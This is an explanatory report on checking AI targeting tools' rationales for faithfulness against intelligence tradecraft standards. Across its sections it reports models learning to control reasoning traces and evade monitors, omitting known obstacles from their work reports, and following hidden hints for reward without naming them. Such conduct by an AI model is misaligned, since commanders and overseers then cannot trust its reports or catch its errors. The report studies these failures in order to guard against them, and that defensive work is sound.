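With the note removed, the imagery raises the rate by 24 points, with an interval of about 7 to 41, so the model does respond to the trucks. In the full file, the note alone was nearly enough to produce the answer, so the imagery could add little. A reviewer should therefore report "we found no clear effect of the imagery in this file" rather than "the model ignored the imagery."

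The imagery's effect looks 20 points larger without the note, but the interval for that difference is about −1 to 41, so the staff would need more runs to be sure that the two items interact. Testing every combination of five items takes 32 versions, or 1,600 runs at 50 per version, which is manageable for short answers. Testing every combination is impossible with thousands of reports, but the staff could remove whole groups, such as all the reports from one informant, and then split any group that affects the judgment.

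Editing a file can also make it unnatural. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out that deleting part of an input may lower performance either because that part was important or because the model isn't used to inputs with missing pieces. If every file the model normally works with contains a headquarters note, a file without one may get an odd answer just because it is unfamiliar.

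The staff can guard against this by replacing the note instead of deleting it. One version could contain a note of similar length about fuel deliveries, and another could say that headquarters has not assessed the building. If both lower the rate about as much as deletion does, the drop probably isn't caused by the mere absence of text.

A person also needs to read each edited file. Matton and colleagues found that the model they used to edit questions sometimes made mistakes, and that their method could fail when two details carried overlapping information. In the invented case, if the note were deleted but the file's title were still "Weapons store, northern district", the model could get headquarters' view from the title, and the test would understate that view's influence.

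Testing many items also produces false alarms. If five items have no effect and each is tested with a 95 per cent interval, the chance that at least one appears to matter is up to 23 per cent. With 20 such items, it is up to 64 per cent. This objection does not apply to the note in the example, because even a 99 per cent interval for its effect runs from about 30 to 70 points.

For weaker effects, the staff should repeat the test with new runs. Measuring an effect on the runs that first drew attention to it favours effects that chance has exaggerated. For this reason, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which samples 30 responses with a change to the prompt and 30 without, uses separate responses to identify the changes that matter and to measure their effects.

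An average over many files can also hide the problem. Suppose the note changes the answer in 2 files out of 100, and neither rationale mentions it. A score that counts only those two files as failures would be 98 per cent. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports how often an explanation mentions the change when the answer flipped. In this example, that figure would be zero out of two.

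A harder objection is that an influence can shape a rationale without being named in it. Exame reports research by Zaman and Srivastava on hints of this kind, in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. The headquarters note might lead the model to read the crates as ammunition crates, and the rationale might then accurately report the steps that followed. That rationale would be partly right about how the model reached its answer, but it would leave out the note, which the commander most needs to hear about.

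A rerun also doesn't explain what happens inside the network. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how hints from an authority affected three reasoning models. A monitor (here, a program that checks a model's work) correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not, but seven analyses of the networks did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A targeting staff usually needs to know only that the note changed the answer.

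### How informative reasoning traces remain

If the tool shows its reasoning trace, the reviewer can read the trace and also edit it to see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests replacing a statement in the reasoning with its negation. If the trace contains "the trucks arrive at night" and the model gives the same answer after the reviewer changes this to "no trucks arrive at night", the statement was irrelevant to the answer. Redundant evidence limits this test too, and many commercial tools do not let users edit a trace.

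Traces seem to be most useful when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a finding that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks, but also notes that correct answers often come with invalid traces. The question about the building is short, and a current model could probably answer it without a trace. That is a reason to expect less from its trace than from one for a long calculation.

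Developers have become less optimistic about traces during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their traces as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could control its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

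Pachocki and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, expect traces to become harder to use for monitoring as models grow more capable, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models reason without a trace and how well models control one. They call both measures imperfect substitutes for measuring how much a trace reveals. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a similar warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its pre-release tests of models.

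In a report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This finding is directly relevant to rationales because it concerns the models' reports, not their traces.

The decline in traces varies by model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma, despite its shorter traces, as with the corresponding Gemma model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for traces that carried more information about the models' output. This improved monitoring for three models whose traces other training had made less informative. A staff choosing a tool could reasonably ask whether the developer has trained the model to produce informative traces.

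Reading a trace can make a check less accurate. Exame describes a simulation by the UK institute in which one OpenAI model reviewed another's work for violations. The reviewing model missed 19 per cent of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full trace. Nobody has published the number of cases or an explanation for the result, and other studies have found that traces help. A persuasive trace might have a similar effect on a human reviewer, so recording the results of the intervention test before reading the trace is safer.

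If a trace contains "headquarters already calls this a weapons store, so that is probably right", that is a good reason to test the note first, but the test is still worth running when the trace doesn't mention the note.

### When an unfaithful argument is good enough

One could object that the quality of an argument doesn't depend on what produced it. Nobody rejects a mathematical proof because its author guessed the theorem before proving it. On this view, if the imagery and the crate report support the conclusion, it doesn't matter that the headquarters note led the model to it.

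*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace represents how a model reached its answer from whether the reasoning is valid. An argument can meet ODNI's standard for coherent reasoning even if its author thought of it after reaching the judgment.

The objection succeeds when a reader can check the whole argument without relying on the model. Suppose the file contained a photograph, taken that morning, of rocket launchers on racks inside the building. The argument "The building holds weapons, because this photograph shows them" would be sound even if the model had only copied its conclusion from headquarters. The reviewer would need to verify the photograph's date and location, but could do so without running the model again.

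In the actual rationale, the trucks and crates do not show that the building holds weapons, so somebody has to decide how strongly they support that conclusion. "Very likely" gives the result of that weighing, but the reader can't inspect the weighing itself. In the 50-run example, when the model had the trucks and crates but not the note, it called the building a weapons store in only 42 per cent of runs, so the evidence it cited was usually not enough to produce that judgment.

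The reader also has to trust the model's selection of evidence. A reviewer can read a file of five items and notice that the model left out the telephone call. But with thousands of reports, a model that began with the conclusion could find several genuine items to support it without making a false statement. A test of what influenced the answer is much more useful in that case, because nobody will read everything the model left out.

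Even if the argument were conclusive, the staff would still need to run the model without the note to get the second opinion that headquarters wanted.

The cause of the model's answer also matters much less when an analyst has first recorded her own view of the five items. She still has reason to report that the tool follows headquarters' notes, because the next analyst may have less time to do the same.

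## Scoring a rationale and deciding what to pass on

A commander with ten minutes will not read five sets of test results, so someone on the staff has to combine them into an overall assessment of the rationale and decide which parts of the model's answer to pass on. ODNI has a method for making the overall assessment, which it uses on analysts' reports.

### How ODNI rates reports

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for every tradecraft standard (Bishop, 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). It reports its findings to the congressional intelligence committees and the agencies, and each year it publishes examples of reports that scored well. ODNI's *ICD 203* also requires every agency to run its own evaluation programme, with the analytic standards as the core criteria.

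The rating scale dates from November 2015. For most standards the marks are poor, fair, good and excellent, and the scale describes what a report must do to earn each one. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two evaluators rate a report independently, then discuss their ratings, and a third checks the result.

Bishop says scores have risen steadily over the years. Analysis may have improved, but analysts have also learned what evaluators look for. ODNI has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards.

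A reviewer could mark the answer about the building in the same way, but the scale has several weaknesses:

- Some standards combine separate tasks. Tradecraft standard 1 covers sources and methods, so there is no obvious single mark for a rationale that describes its sources well but not how the model used them.
- Other standards overlap. Arguing for the best explanation involves comparing it with alternatives, so one fault can cost marks under both standard 4 and standard 6.
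- Adding up the marks makes a chart worth as much as sound logic, and lets good marks on one standard make up for a disaster on another.
- A full rating takes a lot of work, because evaluators can't tell whether a report states the right assumptions until they have worked out the assumptions themselves.

A targeting staff can avoid the problem with totals by setting minimum standards. For example, it can fail any rationale that presents an important assumption as fact. It can also save time by starting from full marks, looking for specific faults, and stopping at the first one that would change the judgment.

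Bishop also describes a team of editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who labelled each correction with the tradecraft standard it related to. A staff that labelled its corrections to a model's answers in the same way would know after a month which standards the model fails most often.

### How far raters agree

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether different people give the same report the same marks. They recruited 15 raters with experience of marking essays who had, or were studying for, postgraduate degrees in the humanities. None had used the standards before. After two hours of practice and discussion, each rater marked the same 64 reports over four days without conferring. The reports answered four hypothetical intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it.

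The raters used ODNI's scale with minor changes and left out the standard on consistency with earlier judgments. Marcoci and colleagues added up each rater's marks for a report. They give the maximum total as 31, although the marks they describe add up to only 23.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each report nearly the same mark and close to 0 when the marks are almost no help in telling which report is better. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, those from 0.60 to 0.75 are good, and those above 0.75 are excellent. The last column below is a prediction from a standard formula.

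| Raters whose marks are averaged | Agreement in the experiment | Prediction from the single-rater figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | – |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.634 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.896 |

Reliability was poor with a single rater and just about good with three, so Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three. Even then, reliability varied a lot with the choice of raters, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.80 across different groups of three.

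The prediction uses the Spearman–Brown formula. Suppose a share *r* of the variation in one rater's marks comes from real differences between reports, and the rest, 1 − *r*, comes from the rater's own quirks. Averaging the marks of *k* raters leaves the first part alone and divides the second by *k*, provided that the quirks are independent. The reliability of the average is then:

*r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*), which is the same as *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

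If a single rater's reliability is 0.30, three raters together have a reliability of 0.90 ÷ 1.60, or 0.56, and six have 1.80 ÷ 2.50, or 0.72. Going from one rater to three adds 0.26, but going from three to six adds only 0.16.

Improving the criteria can help almost as much as adding raters. When Marcoci and colleagues dropped the standard on visual material, agreement among three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as it did from doubling the number of raters. Staff who mark short written answers can also leave that standard out.

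The raters also complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said that "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done this badly. Another pointed out that a report could earn "fair" for a probability with no explanation but lose marks for a wrong explanation, which would give both human and machine authors a reason to say less.

These raters were novices working on simple problems. Experienced evaluators may agree more often, though real reports are harder to judge. More raters would not help detect unfaithful rationales, because all of them read the same text. Fifteen people could agree that an answer about the building was excellent without learning that it depended on the headquarters note.

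### Good marks and accurate judgments

In a companion paper, Marcoci and colleagues compared novices' marks with quality ratings from members of their own research team, who knew the problems well. The marks of 41 untrained postgraduates correlated with the team's ratings at only 0.29. Another 36 postgraduates first spent 45 minutes marking a sample report in small groups, and their marks correlated at 0.61.

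Agreement between raters also rose, from 0.294 to 0.612. The improvement is more impressive because the second group marked the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement, but the intervals around both figures are wide enough to include zero. Raters still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments, and logic, which are probably the standards a commander cares about most.

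So a trained group can probably recognise good reasoning with this scale. Marcoci and colleagues left it to a later study to test whether good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They quote two psychologists who call the intelligence community's reliance on that link "a massive institutional bet". They also mention another scholar's remark that a few studies had found a link, but Marcoci and colleagues did not have access to those studies.

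The marks for tradecraft standard 8, on accurate judgments, do not answer the question, because the only levels on its scale are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) similarly says that a judgment should use an absolute term such as "likely", instead of a relative one such as "more likely", and should be clear about what will happen and when.

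All of this concerns how clearly the author states a judgment. Three versions of the judgment about the building would probably get these marks:

- "The building may have links to weapons" is unclear.
- "If the crates held weapons, the building is likely to be a weapons store" is conditioned.
- "The building is very likely a weapons store" is unconditioned, so it gets the top mark even if the building is a repair workshop.

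Evaluators can hardly score a rationale for accuracy before the outcome is known. In *Better Together*, accuracy marks also correlated only weakly with the other marks on the scale (0.19, compared with 0.53 for logic), though this may be partly because accuracy had only three levels.

Under standard 8, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the judgment is clear enough to check and whether the model's judgments tend to be accurate. The reviewer can answer the first question by reading the judgment, but the second requires the model's record in past cases with known outcomes, like the 40 invented cases above. The directive also asks for the most accurate judgment that the information allows, so a clear judgment can fail the standard before anyone searches the building. Here, "very likely" fails because the file supports only a roughly even chance on the earlier illustrative estimates.

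### Models as raters

No staff will find three people to mark every answer from a targeting tool, so there will be pressure to use another model instead. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists several known faults in model raters. They tend to mark generously, and they can prefer an option because of its position in a list, give different marks to the same text on different runs, and let one quality of a text affect their marks for another.

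Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model rater, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference answer 87 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded scales, it matched the reference mark exactly only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, though it was usually within one step. ODNI's scale is also graded, and one step can be the difference between "fair" and "good". The model was much better at detecting answers that were too short than answers that were too long.

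In another test, two model raters marked research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. They disagreed on about 28 per cent of the criteria that involved critical analysis, but only about 15 per cent of those that involved listing points or giving detail. This is discouraging for scoring against ICD 203, which is mostly about critical analysis.

RAND, a research institute that does much work for the US government, released a tool for testing model raters in February 2026. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to generate test cases that show where a given model and set of criteria produce unreliable marks. The paper mentions some further faults in model raters, including a preference for long answers and for their own writing, and cites studies in which a simple rater with clear criteria did as well as more complicated ones.

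A staff can run a basic version of such a test itself by padding the answer about the building with a paragraph that adds no information, or putting the same content under headings, and checking whether the mark changes. The staff should also avoid having the same model write and mark an answer.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but repeated runs of one model share some of the same errors, so they are not equivalent to many raters. Suppose 30 per cent of the variation in a model's marks comes from the real quality of the answers, 35 per cent from random differences between runs, and 35 per cent from a fixed preference, for example for long answers. Averaging six runs reduces only the random part. The averages would have an apparent reliability of 0.92, but real quality would account for only 42 per cent of their variation, and no number of runs could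 raise that above 46 per cent. Using models from several developers would help only to the extent that their preferences differ.

Very little evidence addresses ICD 203 directly. Ariadne's *LLM-rubric scoring of analytic standards (ICD-203)* (2026) describes a small open-source project in which an AI agent writes analytic notes and Claude scores them from 1 to 5 on alternatives, argument, relevance and accuracy. Claude scores one standard at a time and gives its reasons before each score. Ordinary software checks the citations and likelihood terms. The developers have no human scores to compare with Claude's, so they recommend using its scores only to track changes over time.

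A suitable test would resemble the one in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which compares a model's marks for computer-security reports with those of experienced practitioners. Because the real reports are private, the researchers also generated ten artificial ones and used a model to discard weak candidates. That could make the artificial set easier for a model to mark. ODNI has years of marked reports and could run a much better test.

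A model rater is most useful for finding faults that a person can confirm, such as a claim with no source. It should also be able to answer "cannot assess", an option Rao and Callison-Burch include in their software. That is the only correct answer when a rater that sees just the text is asked whether the judgment depended on the imagery.

### What tested systems have achieved

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies, mostly of AI for intelligence from public sources and for computer security. They separate drafting a report from what they call verified intelligence production, which has four requirements:

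- a reader can trace every claim to a source;
- the confidence levels are calibrated;
- the report brings out disagreements between sources;
- an analyst has checked it for errors and for material planted by an adversary.

No study showed a system that met all four. The most thorough test in the review used a workflow from Microsoft's security operations, in which models had to sort articles, search for more information and draft a report. The models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complicated questions about who was behind an attack. In a different study, GPT-4o scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about computer security, against an average of 72 per cent for human experts. A high score on that kind of exam is therefore not a good reason for a headquarters to choose a tool.

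Palmieri and colleagues selected their studies by hand, and many of the models studied are now old, so a newer system may well meet the four requirements. Their central case study examines a system that Palmieri helped to build, though they criticise its evaluation freely.

The four requirements do not include faithfulness, so an answer about the building could meet all of them and still have come from the headquarters note.

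### Writing to the rubric

Suppose a developer puts the tradecraft standards in the model's instructions, and the model now answers:

"The building is very likely a weapons store. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because our human source's report of crates is second-hand and three weeks old. Recent imagery of covered trucks at night is our most important evidence. We assume that the trucks and crates carried weapons. If they carried vehicle parts, the building is more likely a repair workshop, which would also explain the registry entry and an order for brake parts. We find this explanation less persuasive because a workshop has little need for covered trucks at night. A search that found only vehicle parts would change our judgment."

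This is a much better text. A reviewer might give the two answers these illustrative marks:

| Tradecraft standard | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources (0–3) | 1 | 3 |
| 2. Uncertainty (0–3) | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Information, assumptions and judgments (0–3) | 0 | 3 |
| 4. Alternatives (0–3) | 1 | 3 |
| 5. Relevance (0–3) | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Argument (0–3) | 1 | 3 |
| 8. Accuracy, as clarity (0–2) | 2 | 2 |
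| Total out of 20 | 7 | 18 |

The new answer still omits the note. If removing the note has the same effect as before, the model has become better at describing the evidence but no more faithful. The claim that the imagery is "our most important evidence" is false, and the original answer didn't make it.

Training on such marks would have the same weakness, because the marks depend only on the text and the file. A rationale gets the same mark whether or not it describes what produced the judgment. Training could also make rationales less faithful. A rationale that said "Headquarters already calls this building a weapons store, and I followed the note" would score badly for argument and alternatives, so a model trained for high marks would learn not to write it, even when it is true.

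Nobody seems to have tested this directly with ICD 203. Rao and Callison-Burch show how marks from a rubric can serve as rewards in training, so a method is available. Ariadne's developers expect their agent to write better notes if it is told which standards it will be marked on, but this is only a plan, and they give no results. The closest evidence is an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which models learned to follow planted hints for reward but almost never mentioned them. The reward was for particular answers, so the experiment shows only that training can change what a model does without changing what it discloses.

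Giving the model the standards may still be worthwhile, because comparing alternatives before it answers may lead it to a better judgment, and a clearer text is easier to check. A staff should run past cases with and without the standards and compare the rationales' marks, how often the judgments were right, and how often the rationales named an influence that an intervention test had found. If only the marks rise, the standards have mainly improved the wording.

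A developer could also reward the third measure. Zhou and colleagues trained small models on the results of reruns, and the models became much better at naming what they had relied on, except when the influence was in the tool's standing instructions.

### Effects on readers

A well-written rationale may also make readers less careful. In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested the checklist that Blasch and colleagues had drawn from ICD 203. They built two systems, one that compared photographs of faces and one that summarised documents for an investigative report. Each had one version with features designed to score well on all nine tradecraft standards and another designed to score badly. They recruited 177 experts to use and rate the systems.

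The experts generally gave higher marks to the versions designed to score well, and those who gave a system higher marks also trusted it more. Part of that link may come from each expert's general impression of the system, since the same people gave both ratings. But Salehi and colleagues warn that higher marks may not mean that people and the system perform better together.

Officers' overall accuracy can stay the same even when they accept more wrong targeting recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Officers who see the recommendations alone accept 72 of the right ones and reject 10 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 82 times. When they also see polished rationales, they accept 78 of the right ones but reject only 4 of the wrong ones, which is again 82 correct decisions. But they have now accepted 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and each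 of those could be a strike on the wrong building.

It is unknown whether this happens with rationales written to ICD 203. People sometimes follow automated advice they should reject. Salehi and colleagues recall that in the Iraq war the Patriot missile system wrongly identified allied aircraft as hostile. Its operators approved the recommended attacks, which killed American and British pilots. They also note that people who have seen a system make a mistake tend to start rejecting its good advice.

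Expertise may not protect readers much. Palmieri and colleagues describe a study in which professional threat hunters, who search networks for intruders, were as likely to believe fake reports written by a model as genuine ones. Only ten people took part. The model had also learned to write fakes, so its reports were a harder test than an ordinary unfaithful rationale would be.

A headquarters could measure the effect on its own officers using past cases in which the tool was wrong. It would show half the officers the full rationale and the other half only the recommendation and the file, then count how often each group followed the tool. It should also include cases in which the tool was right, so that officers can't do well by rejecting every recommendation.

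### Deciding what to pass on

By this stage the reviewer has two results, one for the text and one for the intervention tests. Here a rationale passes the tests if it names every item that clearly changed the judgment, and if removing all its stated reasons at once also changes the judgment. The second condition guards against stated reasons that had no influence on the judgment. The reviewer removes the reasons together because removing only one may have no visible effect if another can take its place.

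| Text against the standards | Intervention tests | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Meets them | Pass | Pass on the judgment and the rationale, with the descriptor for the model and the test results |
| Meets them | Fail | Keep the evidence that checks out and discard the rationale. Have an analyst make a new judgment, and report the influence that the rationale left out |
| Fails them | Pass | Have an analyst correct the text from the file. If a correction changes the likelihood, treat the result as a new judgment |
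| Fails them | Fail | Discard the answer, start again from the file, and tell the people who run the tool |

The second case is the most dangerous because nothing in the text gives a reader reason to be suspicious. The new answer about the building is an example. An analyst can reuse its account of the evidence but has to discard both the rationale and the term "very likely", because that term came from a judgment that depended on the note.

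In the third case, asking the model to fix its own text would produce a new rationale, and the earlier test results would not apply to it. Some faults are also in the judgment itself, so rewording would not fix them. If the rationale correctly shows that the model gave weight to the commander's hope of finding a weapons store, the rationale is faithful but the judgment is not independent. The staff should then run the question again without mentioning that hope.

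A pass in both columns does not show that the judgment is true, so the model's record on past cases matters too. A pass covers only the items the staff tested.

The original answer about the building fails both ways. It presents an assumption as fact and leaves out the telephone call, and its judgment depended heavily on a note it never mentions. After starting again from the file, an analyst might tell the commander:

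"We judge there is a roughly even chance the building is a weapons store. Trucks at night and a second-hand report of crates fit that explanation, while the business registry and an order for brake parts fit a repair workshop. An AI tool rated a weapons store very likely, but it gave that rating much less often when we withheld headquarters' assessment."

The analyst is responsible for this judgment and can defend every sentence of it. The commander also learns that the tool's answer is not a second opinion.

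### When time is short

Timeliness is one of the analytic standards, and even a perfect review fails to meet it if it arrives after the decision. Staff can do most of the testing before anything is urgent. If they have already run the tool on typical files, they will know whether it follows headquarters' notes and can set it to withhold them by default.

When an urgent answer arrives, the staff can do the checks in this order:

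1. Compare the answer with the file for missing evidence and for assumptions that it presents as facts.
2. Run the question again without any existing judgment in the file.
3. Run both versions several more times, all at once if the software allows it.

A single rerun is weak evidence, because the answer may change by chance. Even ten runs of each version are barely enough to detect an influence as large as the headquarters note. If the note had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 9 "store" answers out of 10 with it and 4 out of 10 without it would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The staff could reasonably treat such a gap as a warning, since withholding a rationale does little harm compared with a mistaken strike.

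If there is no time even for this, the staff should tell the commander, "We have not tested what this answer depends on." They should treat an untested rationale like one that failed, and pass on the evidence and an analyst's own judgment instead. If the file has thousands of items and no analyst can read enough of it to form a view, the staff should tell the commander that too.

ODNI's ICD 206 allows 30 days for late sourcing, but only for citations and source descriptors, so the analyst still has to state the uncertainty and assumptions at the time. An agency that expects mission-critical circumstances to regularly prevent compliance can also apply in writing to exempt a whole type of product.

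Adding sources late carries a particular risk with a language model. If someone asks the model three weeks later for sources to support "very likely a weapons store", it could return real, relevant citations that had nothing to do with the original answer.

To prevent this, the staff should save the complete input, the model's version and settings, and the answer on the day the model produces it. They can then cite the model's actual input in the reissued product. They can also run the intervention tests late, provided the supplier has not withdrawn the model. If the tests show that the note determined the answer, the staff should say so in the reissued product, even if the strike has already taken place.
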